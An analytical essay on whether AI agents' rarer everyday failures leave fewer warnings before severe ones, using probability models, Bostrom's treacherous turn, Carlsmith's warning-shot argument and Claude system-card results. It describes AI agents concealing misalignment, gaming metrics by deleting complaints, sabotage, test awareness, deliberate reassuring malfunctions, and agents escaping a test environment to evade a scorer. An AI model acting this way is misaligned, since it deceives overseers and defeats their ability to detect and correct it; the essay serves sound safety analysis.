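# Whether rarer everyday failures of AI agents mean fewer warnings before severe ones

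## The question and a simple model of warnings

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account. The user states a goal in a sentence or two and the agent works out the steps. An agent's mistakes can change things directly, whereas bad advice from a chatbot has no effect until somebody follows it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes decline to act, points out that a deleted record, a sent message or a committed payment may have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next.

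Most technology becomes safe enough to use through iterative correction, in which people deploy it, observe how it fails, fix the causes and repeat. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes this as the normal method in most technical fields, and adds that it depends on people being able to see the problems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a version of this method as company policy. Under "iterative deployment", the company releases a system, studies its use in the world and applies the lessons to the next one.

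Agents that make fewer ordinary mistakes provide less evidence for this process. The worry is that developers and regulators will lose the small failures that would have alerted them to rare, severe ones, so that the first clear sign of a dangerous defect is a disaster. It isn't obvious that this follows, since correction is supposed to reduce mistakes. But much depends on what people conclude when they see few failures. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that OpenAI's post inclines the company to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer who decides that way would treat a shortage of visible failures as sufficient reason to release a model, whatever caused the shortage.

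### Small failures, near misses and warning shots

A hypothetical wholesaler of bicycle parts gives an agent access to its email account and customer files. The agent sends a catalogue to the wrong customer, and the office apologises and resends it. This is an everyday failure, a kind that is frequent and visible and does small or reversible harm. A severe failure is a rare action whose harm is large, spreads to outsiders or cannot be undone, such as emailing the bank details of 4,000 customers to a stranger. If the mail server bounces that email because the attachment is too big, the wholesaler has had a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. If the agent sends one customer's bank details to one wrong address and the customer complains, the wholesaler has had a warning shot, a limited failure that gives visible evidence of a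 danger before the danger causes severe harm.

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guidance defines near misses as events that stopped short of an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The bounced email would probably qualify, but the wholesaler would learn nothing from it if nobody opened the bounce notice.

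"Warning shot" is harder to define. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in practice people apply the term to whatever event would convince them, which is circular because it means only that they will believe in the risk once something makes them believe in it. Defining the term by the evidence an event contains, whether or not it persuades anyone, avoids this circularity and allows for warning shots that nobody heeds.

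Some monitoring schemes assume that small events will come before severe ones. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method from the intelligence services to set out a scale of warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, level 2 isolated incidents in deployed systems, level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm, and level 5 the failure of both controls and corrective measures. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually. The scale is useful if they are right, but not if a system can go from level 1 to level 5 with little in between. How often that would happen depends on the relative size of two rates.

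### How many warnings to expect

Suppose that each task has a chance p of a visible everyday failure and an independent chance q of a severe one. The first severe failure then happens after 1/q tasks on average. Each of those tasks has a chance p of an everyday failure, so the mean number of everyday failures by then is p/q.

The chance of getting no warning at all is the chance that the first failure anyone sees is severe. This equals the share of severe failures among tasks where something goes wrong, which is q/(p + q) if we neglect the tiny chance of both an everyday and a severe failure on the same task.

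| | p | q | Mean number of warnings | Chance that the severe failure comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Only p falls a hundredfold | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | about 9% |
| Both fall a hundredfold | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |

If an agent's everyday and severe failures become rarer by the same proportion, the average number of warnings before a severe failure stays the same. That number falls only if severe failures decline by a smaller proportion than everyday ones. In that case, the average also makes the situation look safer than it is, because the number of warnings varies widely from one agent to the next. With an average of ten warnings, about one agent in four would produce two or fewer before its first severe failure.

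Ordinary benchmarks can't settle whether the premise holds, since they mostly report average success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test 15 models and measure how often an agent violates a constraint separately from how severe the violations are. They multiply the two into a risk score but leave it out of their overall reliability figure, because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Even so, their severity scale runs only from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1.0 for a high-severity one, so one high-severity violation counts the same as four low-severity ones. In the talk *It's time to be right*, an engineer at Amazon Web Services also treats frequency and seriousness as separate axes, and calls for benchmarks that record seriousness. The engineer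 puts agents with rare but serious defects in an "odd corner" of the market, fit mainly for experts who can review the output closely, but a low failure rate also gives them a reason to stop reviewing.

Counts of real misbehaviour depend heavily on the set-up. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, or about one in 12. The testers found no resulting harm. The article warns against reading this as a rate for commercial products, since the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports six incidents in 141,006 evaluations at one laboratory, or about one in 23,500, but it is weak evidence because it summarises a vendor-sponsored article. Neither figure is an estimate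 of q. Values as low as one in a million are hard to check directly, because ten thousand test runs would have only a 1% chance of showing a single severe failure. The numbers in the table only illustrate how the quantities relate.

### Which warnings are worth having

Many everyday failures carry no information about severe ones. If the wholesaler's agent rounds a price wrongly, the office learns nothing about whether its customers' bank details are safe. But if the agent misdirected the catalogue because it picks recipients by the closest matching name, that defect is a shared cause of everyday and severe failures, since it could also send the bank details to the wrong person.

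Let c be the fraction of everyday failures that share a cause with the severe one, and let r be the chance that somebody notices such a failure and acts on it. The mean number of useful warnings is then c × r × p/q.

Suppose that 1% of the noisier agent's 1,000 warnings share a cause with the severe failure, and that the office follows up one in ten of those. That leaves one useful warning, so the chance that the severe failure arrives before any useful warning is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, compared with 0.1% in the simpler model. The quieter agent gives only ten warnings, but if half of them share the cause and the office follows up 80% of those, four are useful. The chance of getting none in time is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the office is more likely to learn in time from the quieter agent, even though it makes a hundredth as many visible mistakes.

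This has a limit, because neither c nor r can exceed one. If an office already investigates everything and its agent's every slip is relevant, it cannot raise c or r to make up for a hundredfold fall in p.

A fall in p can also change c, so it would be wrong to hold c fixed. With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 1%, relevant failures occur once in 100,000 tasks. Suppose the developer removes all the other kinds of failure, such as bad rounding and clumsy formatting. Then p falls to 1 in 100,000 and c rises to 100%. Total warnings per severe failure drop from 1,000 to ten, but the wholesaler still gets all ten relevant ones.

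People will disagree about c in any real case, because someone has to diagnose the cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon. The laboratories then blame misuse, or conclude that the model was too dumb to detect the trick that got around its safeguards and that the fix is a smarter model. The supplement argues that early disasters would come from much weaker systems than the ones it warns about, which makes it easy to deny that the causes are the same.

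Some direct evidence about r is discouraging. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of agent failure and asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of them. The more severe the users judged a kind of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Agents bypassing security controls and agents taking consequential steps without asking were among the kinds rated both severe and hard to notice. Those are the small failures one would most expect to share a cause with a large one, so r may be lowest where c is highest. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they rated short written scenarios, so the results are better evidence of what users expect to notice than of what they do notice.

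The same study suggests that people forget much of what they do notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked the participants to recall a failure unprompted, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Of those asked about excessive flattery, 81% had experienced it, but nobody had brought it up. The most common long-term remedy was to reword the instructions to the agent, which helps that user but doesn't alert the developer to the failure.

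AI laboratories can also be slow to notice failures. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive at a security company, cites Anthropic's statement that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, used three workshops and a literature review to list gaps in the monitoring of deployed AI systems in general. It also recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

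### Repairing a cause or losing a symptom

There are two ways to stop the misdirected catalogues. The wholesaler can restrict the agent to addresses looked up by customer number, so that both catalogues and bank details go to the right people, and p and q fall together. Or the developer can train the agent until it gets catalogue mailings right, while leaving it to match names everywhere else. The complaints stop in this case too, but only p falls, and the office loses its best clue that bank details could still go to the wrong people.

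An outsider can't easily tell these apart, though it helps to look for improvement outside the areas the developer repaired. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed, and it paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations, worked on the model's behaviour and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI found that progress on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, as one would expect if the repair had reached a cause. However, this is the company's own account, and its evidence from production is mostly limited to behaviour that somebody noticed.

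The US guidance of October 2026 addresses the same hazard. As The National Law Review summarises it, developers who recover from an incident during training should avoid reinforcing the behaviour that led to it or making later bad behaviour harder to detect. Training against a visible act can suppress the act without removing the tendency behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described the extreme case, in which a capable enough system conceals its failures. In that case, r is nearly zero.

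### Failures per task and failures per year

These chances are per task, but the public experiences failures per year. Suppose agents of the first type carry out a million tasks a year. They produce 1,000 everyday failures and, on average, one severe failure. If p falls a hundredfold, q stays the same, and use grows to 100 million tasks a year, there are still 1,000 everyday failures a year, so complaints look much as they did before, but severe failures rise to an average of 100 a year.

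Growth in use does not change p/q, but it shortens the time between failures. At 100 million tasks a year, a severe failure happens every three or four days, and the ten warnings that precede it on average all fall within those days. That is too little time to diagnose and repair a defect. Iterative correction needs enough time between the warning and the harm, which the model's count of warnings doesn't measure.

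What counts as a "task" can also change. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. In their own Reddit data, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over 18 months, while the share involving agents that ran on without progress or wasted resources grew. One explanation they offer is that users responded to better instruction-following by handing over larger and more complex jobs. The Reddit figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates, but they are consistent with p falling per step while the number of steps grows. Users also give agents more authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, emphasizes how much a system may do on its own rather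 than how capable it is. An agent that errs no more often than before can still have a higher q if its owner has given it more access, such as bank details.

### The opposite hypothesis

Rarer failures might make people more alert, which in the model means that r rises as p falls. For example, an office that ignores misdirected emails when they happen every day may investigate one if it is the first in a year.

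A result from Mittal and colleagues points this way. Users who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.6 points less severe, on a five-point scale, than users who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. Familiarity seems to make users more tolerant of failures, but the experienced users may also have known, correctly, that the failure had done little damage. And they rated the failures about half a point easier to notice. So people who rarely encounter a failure might be less likely to notice it but take it more seriously when they do.

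The arithmetic also limits the hypothesis. If p falls a hundredfold and q and c stay the same, r has to rise a hundredfold to compensate, which is possible only if people had been acting on 1% or fewer of the relevant failures. If they had been acting on 10%, perfect attention would raise r only tenfold, leaving the ratio at a tenth of its original value. That improvement would still be useful, and the hypothesis could be entirely right for an organisation that had ignored nearly all relevant failures.

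Actual cases seldom provide values for p, q, c and r, but they usually contain enough information to answer four simpler questions. The answers distinguish disasters that had no relevant small failure before them, as the worry predicts, from those that followed small failures people missed or left uncorrected. More small failures might not have prevented the second kind.

1. Did small failures come first?
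2. Did they share a cause with the severe failure?
3. Did anyone notice them?
4. Did anyone correct the cause?

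## Bostrom's accident scenario and Carlsmith's argument about warning shots

The idea that a good safety record could mislead AI developers predates today's AI agents. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines AI systems that drive trucks and fly military drones. They mostly work well, but occasionally a truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the systems made errors of judgment. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others for smarter systems that would make fewer such errors. The industry builds the smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

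A research group then develops a system with general intelligence. The researchers test it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world, and grow more confident in its behaviour as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a history of false alarms, a clear statistical trend, large industries with a stake in continuing, and excellent test results. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

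In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it starts without warning to reshape the world according to its own values. This would undermine the lesson people drew, because all their data come from the period when cooperating was the AI's best option. An AI with an aim its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while they can still switch it off. During that time it behaves just like an AI with no such aim, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help developers tell the two apart.

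The AI need not have plotted from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, developers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, its badly chosen goal happens to produce good behaviour, and testers can't discover a hidden plan because the AI doesn't have one.

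In Bostrom's story, small failures come first, and people notice them and engineers correct them. But these failures have a different cause from the disaster. The trucks crashed because they judged badly, whereas the final system judges well and pursues an aim nobody intended. In the terms of the earlier model, c is zero, and people would have learned nothing about the later system's aims from a thousand more truck crashes. More crashes would probably have increased the demand for smarter systems. So the people in the story go wrong by treating a fall in one kind of failure as evidence about a different kind, not by losing useful warnings.

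### Carlsmith's argument in seven steps

Carlsmith (2021) does argue that useful warnings disappear, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report is about AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for them, and seek it in ways nobody intended. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10%.

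Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean unintended power-seeking in systems weak enough for people to correct, including cases that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained environment. This is narrower than the definition given earlier, which also covers honest mistakes. His argument in section 6.2 can be summarized as seven premises.

1. Weaker systems are easier to correct, and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. If unintended power-seeking is a real problem, people will therefore probably see it first in fairly weak systems.
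2. Such behaviour is evidence of how well the training methods work. It is most valuable early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to respond.
3. Recognising a problem is different from solving it, and some apparent solutions change only the behaviour people observed.
4. More capable systems are better at modelling what people want to see, and at forecasting which attempts to gain power people would detect and stop.
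5. Warning shots should therefore become rarer as capability grows, whether or not alignment (the match between a system's aims and those its developers intended) has improved.
6. People may take the decline to mean that they have fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence.
7. Even if the danger is widely known, some developers will go ahead, because they think the risk is lower or will accept more of it for profit or competitive advantage.

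Carlsmith concludes that it is overoptimistic to rely on warning shots to bring about an adequate response.

His example for the third premise is lying. If developers penalise a system for lies, it may learn from the training which lies they would detect, and avoid only those. The wholesaler's developer made a similar mistake with the catalogue mailings, but training against lies could be worse because it might also make the remaining lies harder to find, lowering r as well as p.

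For the last premise, Carlsmith compares AI with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments took up the issue at a high level in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem is still growing. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute. He also notes that some decisions, such as product recalls, can be quick.

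In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. This is only loosely relevant to Carlsmith's premise, because a developer can repair a system without stopping it. A better test is how governments responded to the agent incidents of 2026, which a later section discusses.

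### The premise that requires foresight

Only the fourth premise requires an agent that anticipates detection. The fifth and sixth follow from it, and the other four could be true of almost any dangerous technology.

Suppose the bicycle wholesaler judges its agent by the number of open complaints, and the agent learns to delete complaints instead of resolving them. A weak agent deletes them indiscriminately, so customers write again and the office finds out within a week. A more capable agent deletes only complaints from customers who have closed their accounts and are unlikely to write again. The office then thinks the problem has gone away, but the agent is still pursuing the same goal, which neither its developer nor its user intended.

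By contrast, an agent that misdirects bank details because of crude name-matching can't hold the error back until nobody is looking, since nothing in it represents the action as an error. Better name-matching would reduce both visible and invisible mistakes. Carlsmith's argument therefore gives no reason to expect fewer small accidental errors before a severe one. That could still happen for the reasons in the previous section, such as an owner giving a more reliable agent more access, but it would need a separate argument.

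This matters because many current failures seem to be blunders, or close to it. Perez reviews the research and concludes that agents in realistic settings commonly fail by drifting, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they cross a line. In one study he cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. Neither drifting nor his other example, an agent that obeyed too readily, involves concealment by the agent. In that example, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

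These kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart. An agent that disables a shutdown script may have a misdirected goal or may have misunderstood its instructions. A separate section covers the experiments that try to distinguish the two.

### Would a concealing agent really leave no trace?

Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who in 2020 gave the main reason for optimism. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should notice signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably they would then not go ahead with systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways, and would have time to work on solutions.

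The first half of this has held up fairly well. Garfinkel said in 2020 that there were no examples yet, and there are many now. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat, and that none reliably admitted it. The second half depends on how people respond to such findings, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third and seventh premises.

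Carlsmith also doubts that gradual progress guarantees a long period of visible misbehaviour. An agent's understanding of why power would be useful may be closely related to its understanding of why being caught would be bad for it. If the second follows soon after the first, agents could misbehave openly for only a very short time, or not at all, even while general capability rises slowly.

However, an agent that waits for the right moment may misjudge when that moment has come. Suppose 100 agents would each need ten years of preparation to defeat human control, and their independent estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The agent with the lowest estimate would act first, after about five years on average. Its attempt would probably fail, and people would learn what the others were planning. A group of agents with varied flaws would therefore tend to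 be exposed by its most overconfident member.

The result depends on the number of independent estimates. With three, the lowest would average a little over eight years, and a single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Companies run many copies of a few models, and copies of a model probably share its errors, so the effective number could be much closer to three than to 100. The agents might also be able to coordinate, in which case the overconfident ones would not have to act alone.

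Frequent replacement might force some agents to act early. An agent that expects its developer to retrain it next month could try a plan that will probably fail, because it won't get another chance. But Bostrom anticipated this too, noting that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its developers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the failure would trust its successor more. In that case a small failure would mislead the engineers, which is worse than giving them no evidence. Such a deliberate malfunction seems far-fetched for current agents, since it requires confidently predicting how a particular group of engineers will react.

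Uneven capabilities are a more ordinary reason to expect visible failures. A system may be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at guessing who reads the logs. Perez recounts how OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and set about evading an automated scorer, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Unevenness could also favour concealment. If agents become good at deception and at judging their own chances before they become good at seizing power, their first serious attempt may succeed.

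Frequent minor cheating is also difficult to conceal. An agent that cheats on 1,000 tasks a year must keep the risk of discovery on each task to about one in 20,000 to have a 95% chance of going unnoticed all year. An agent that cheated only when a great deal was at stake would find it easier to avoid discovery. A long record without incidents is therefore much more likely if an agent rarely misbehaves than if it cheats often and hides it. The agent may rarely misbehave because it has no wish to, or because it is waiting until more is at stake.

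### What a quiet year would show

Suppose a developer's agents go a full year without an incident, meaning that nobody catches one deliberately working around the limits on its task. Before that year, the developer thought there was a 60% chance that the agents were safe, a 30% chance that they were misaligned and clumsy, and a 10% chance that they were misaligned and able to conceal it. The chance of a year without an incident is 95% if the agents are safe, allowing for false alarms, 10% if they are clumsy, and 95% if they can conceal their misalignment.

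By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a quiet year under that hypothesis. The products are 0.57, 0.03 and 0.095. Dividing each by their sum, 0.695, gives the new probabilities. The same calculation applies to a second quiet year if the years are independent under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of a quiet year | After one quiet year | After two |
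|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 95% | 82% | 85% |
| Misaligned and clumsy | 30% | 10% | 4% | under 1% |
| Misaligned and concealing | 10% | 95% | 14% | 14% |

The quiet year lowers the chance that the agents are misaligned from 40% to 18%, almost entirely because it makes clumsy misalignment less likely. The safe hypothesis remains six times as likely as the concealing one, whether after one quiet year or 20, so this kind of evidence alone can never raise the probability that the agents are safe above six in seven, or about 86%. After one quiet year, the concealing hypothesis accounts for about three quarters of the remaining risk, up from a quarter at the start.

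Carlsmith's fourth premise changes the starting probabilities. Suppose the developer releases a more capable model that is just as likely to be misaligned, but much better at concealing it if so. The probabilities are now 60% that the model is aligned, 10% that it is misaligned and conceals it poorly, and 30% that it is misaligned and conceals it well. A quiet year then lowers the chance of misalignment only from 40% to 34%, so the same incident record is much weaker evidence of alignment than before.

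These results depend heavily on the developer's initial probability of concealment, 10% or 30%, and people disagree about that figure. One reason to set it high is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI threatens to disempower humanity. If he is right, the developer should lower the figure, though perhaps not by much, because the agent that deletes complaints has something to hide even though it doesn't want power over anyone.

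Time could eventually distinguish a safe agent from a concealing one. A LessWrong contributor who writes as dvd considers an AI that could plausibly start a war with humanity and win, but still does nothing hostile. dvd thinks there is then a fairly good chance that it is safe, contrary to the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the example, if a concealing agent that could win would strike within the year half the time, another quiet year doubles the odds in favour of safety, from six to one to 12 to one. The reasoning is sound, but nobody could use it as a safety test, because the evidence would count only once the agent was in a position to win. dvd acknowledges a real chance that everyone dies in this scenario.

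### More measurement, or intervention without it

A developer who doesn't want to wait can try to make concealment harder. If better monitoring and covert tests cut a concealing agent's chance of a quiet year from 95% to 50%, and the other figures in the table stay the same, one quiet year lowers the probability of concealment from 10% to about 8% instead of raising it to 14%.

This fits the position that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. He says that if no early warning appears, the most likely reason is that people did too little of the right kinds of measurement. He expects dangers to grow continuously, partly by default and partly because researchers can arrange their work to make that happen. He also objects to policy that assumes otherwise. He says that an argument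 for costly action against a danger that gives no measurable sign has the same structure as an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow.

Narayanan also worries about safety measures that prevent every small failure. If they ever break down, society will face the problem for the first time in its severe form, without what he calls an "immune system" built up against weaker versions. This is close to the worry about rarer everyday failures, but he draws a different lesson from it, which is to let society develop defences against weak systems and strengthen those defences as the systems improve.

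Cotra thinks the warning could be much shorter, because AI companies might use their best systems almost entirely for their own research, and outsiders would then see little until the systems were very capable. She also doubts that AI systems could reliably keep one another in check, since powerful misaligned systems might coordinate against human control. Cotra proposes a remedy that Narayanan supports, which is to examine logs, surveys and experiments inside the companies that show how far staff defer to AI systems. He says that evidence of rapidly growing deference would substantially change his views.

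Measurement can fail in the same way as the incident record if the agent recognises the tests. Carlsmith points out that an agent that wants to be deployed has a reason to pass tests for deception and to make people think they have solved the problem. The example works only if concealing agents have actually become less likely to have a quiet year, and a developer who wrongly believes they have will be too confident.

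Perez draws a legal conclusion from Carlsmith's argument. He writes that if more capable systems misbehave only in ways that people won't detect, a decline in warning shots would mean that the risk has become harder to observe, not that it has diminished. A lack of recorded incidents would then no longer justify concluding that intervention is unnecessary. Among other reforms, he proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed for a decision to stop a system.

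The second claim is well founded, even in the first version of the example. After a quiet year, the chance that the agents are misaligned is still 18%, and a regulator could reasonably want safeguards against that. The first claim is too strong unless nearly every misaligned system is good at concealing its misalignment. If many conceal it badly, a fall in incidents does show that the risk has diminished, though by less than the fall suggests. Perez himself cautions that the experiments on deception and resistance to shutdown show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. A regulator who dismissed every improvement in the record as concealment would also be unable to tell when a repair had worked.

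## Successive Claude models: fewer reckless actions and larger stakes

Bostrom and Carlsmith both describe AI systems that misbehave less and less while staying dangerous. Anthropic's Claude models allow a partial check on whether this is happening to real agents. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, which reports its capabilities, tests and risks. The 2026 series consists of Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5, and then Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September). Only selected customers can use the Mythos models.

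### Whether reckless actions are becoming rarer

In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls an action reckless when the model appears to ignore a safety limit that is common sense or part of its instructions. In one fairly direct test of this, Anthropic placed the model partway through a job on a simulated live computer system, with a second model generating the system's responses. The job was hard to finish without side effects, time was short, and there was no human to ask.

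Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time. Anthropic graded it "ineffective" another 0.5% of the time, for instance because it gave up without checking properly for a safe solution. Its total failure rate was therefore 0.8%, but most of those failures consisted of doing too little. Anthropic describes both the destructive and the ineffective rates as a significant improvement on all its earlier models.

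The other results come from different kinds of measurement.

| Model | What Anthropic measured | Result | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Destructive actions in a simulated live system | 0.3% | Opus 4.6 and other models that took the same test |
| Mythos Preview | Attempts to get round restrictions in internal use | Under 0.01% of completions | Later models, very roughly |
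| Opus 4.8 | Attempts to get past a network block in internal use | Under 0.01% of completions | Other models, very roughly |
| Opus 4.8 | Recklessness score in simulated scenarios | Better than Opus 4.7 | Models in the same card |
| Mythos 5 | Overall behaviour in tests | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | A ranking, not a rate |
| Opus 5 | Attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and to access services illegitimately | Under 0.01% of completions | Mythos 5, which had a similar rate |
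| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | "Low" | A judgement, not a rate |

These rows don't show a falling rate. Three of them give the same upper limit, and a rate could fall a hundredfold or rise several times over while staying below it. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 covers attempts to get past a network block, while its figure for Opus 5 also includes attempts to get around safety filters. A completion is also only a single stretch of output, and a long task may need hundreds of them. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean an attempt in almost 2% of tasks.

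Comparisons within one card are more reliable, because Anthropic puts the older models through the same tests as the new one. In its main behavioural audit, an "investigator" model invents a situation and probes the model under study, and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these sessions per model for the Mythos Preview card. For the Opus 4.8 card, it ran about 2,600, added scenarios and replaced one of its two investigators. Scores from the two cards therefore aren't directly comparable, but in the second card's tests Opus 4.8 was clearly less reckless than Opus 4.7.

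The audit is also biased in favor of new models, because Anthropic tested recklessness by having the investigator continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had behaved badly. A new model that was just as reckless, but in other situations, would look better than it was. Anthropic points this out and doubts that the effect is large. An outsider faces the same difficulty with the bicycle wholesaler's agent, which may have stopped misdirecting catalogues while still matching names.

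Even taken at face value, the improvement is uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June, did about as well on these tests as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, released in April. It also said that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

Results from outside tests are also uneven. Testers inserted the start of an attempt to sabotage AI safety research into a model's record of its own work, then checked whether the model continued it. Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Mythos Preview 7%, down from 12% in an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported 0% for Opus 4.7 and 1% for Opus 4.8. It also reported 7% for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the two sets of figures are comparable.

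When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its written reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The more capable model was harder to read when it misbehaved, which is the direction Carlsmith's fourth premise predicts. However, none of these models started such sabotage unprompted in the tests, and a real agent might never be partway through an attempt it hadn't begun.

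Good scores could also reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that it was considering this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Opus 4.8 could easily tell fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions in a working coding environment. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Opus 4.8, its behaviour changed only modestly, which is some reassurance that the models don't behave well only because they recognise a test.

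Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose and ran the tests and often used Claude models as judges. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the results. But it also published many unfavorable results, and outside testers' findings were broadly consistent with its own.

Everyday failures in general may not be disappearing, because Rabanser and colleagues also found that the reliability of agents has lagged behind their accuracy. An agent can solve more tasks than its predecessor and still fail unpredictably on a task that it solved yesterday. Recklessness is only one part of p, the chance of a visible everyday failure on a task in the earlier model. Recklessness may be falling quickly in Anthropic's tests while p falls slowly, and users still report accidents such as deleted databases. If p is falling slowly, small failures will not become scarce soon.

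### The mountain guide

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was by a significant margin the best-aligned model it had released, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most remote parts.

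For example, suppose the novice makes a dangerous mistake on one climb in 50, on easy routes where one such mistake in 1,000 kills somebody. The seasoned guide makes a dangerous mistake on one climb in 500, but on routes where one in 20 kills somebody. On average, the novice then has a fatal accident every 50,000 climbs, and the seasoned guide has one every 10,000. The seasoned guide makes dangerous mistakes a tenth as often but has fatal accidents five times as often, and the number of survivable mistakes for each fatal one drops from 999 to 19.

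This differs from Bostrom's story, in which the truck crashes had nothing to do with the final disaster. The guide's small and large accidents have the same cause, so each of the 19 survivable mistakes is a useful warning. A climbing club that investigated all of them would have a good chance of acting in time, but one that waited for a pattern might not.

Skill is the simplest of the several mechanisms this comparison covers. An agent that is very good at breaking into software, as Mythos Preview is, can do more damage whether it acts on a bad aim or on a misunderstanding. This skill raises q, the chance of a severe failure on a task, unless bad decisions become rare enough to offset it.

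Anthropic adds that capable models often choose methods that ordinary users find unintuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. This lowers r, the chance that someone notices a relevant failure and acts on it.

Its last point is that people can productively give a capable model more autonomy and more powerful access, which gives them a reason to watch it less closely. Wider permissions raise q and less frequent checking lowers r, so the two changes need different remedies.

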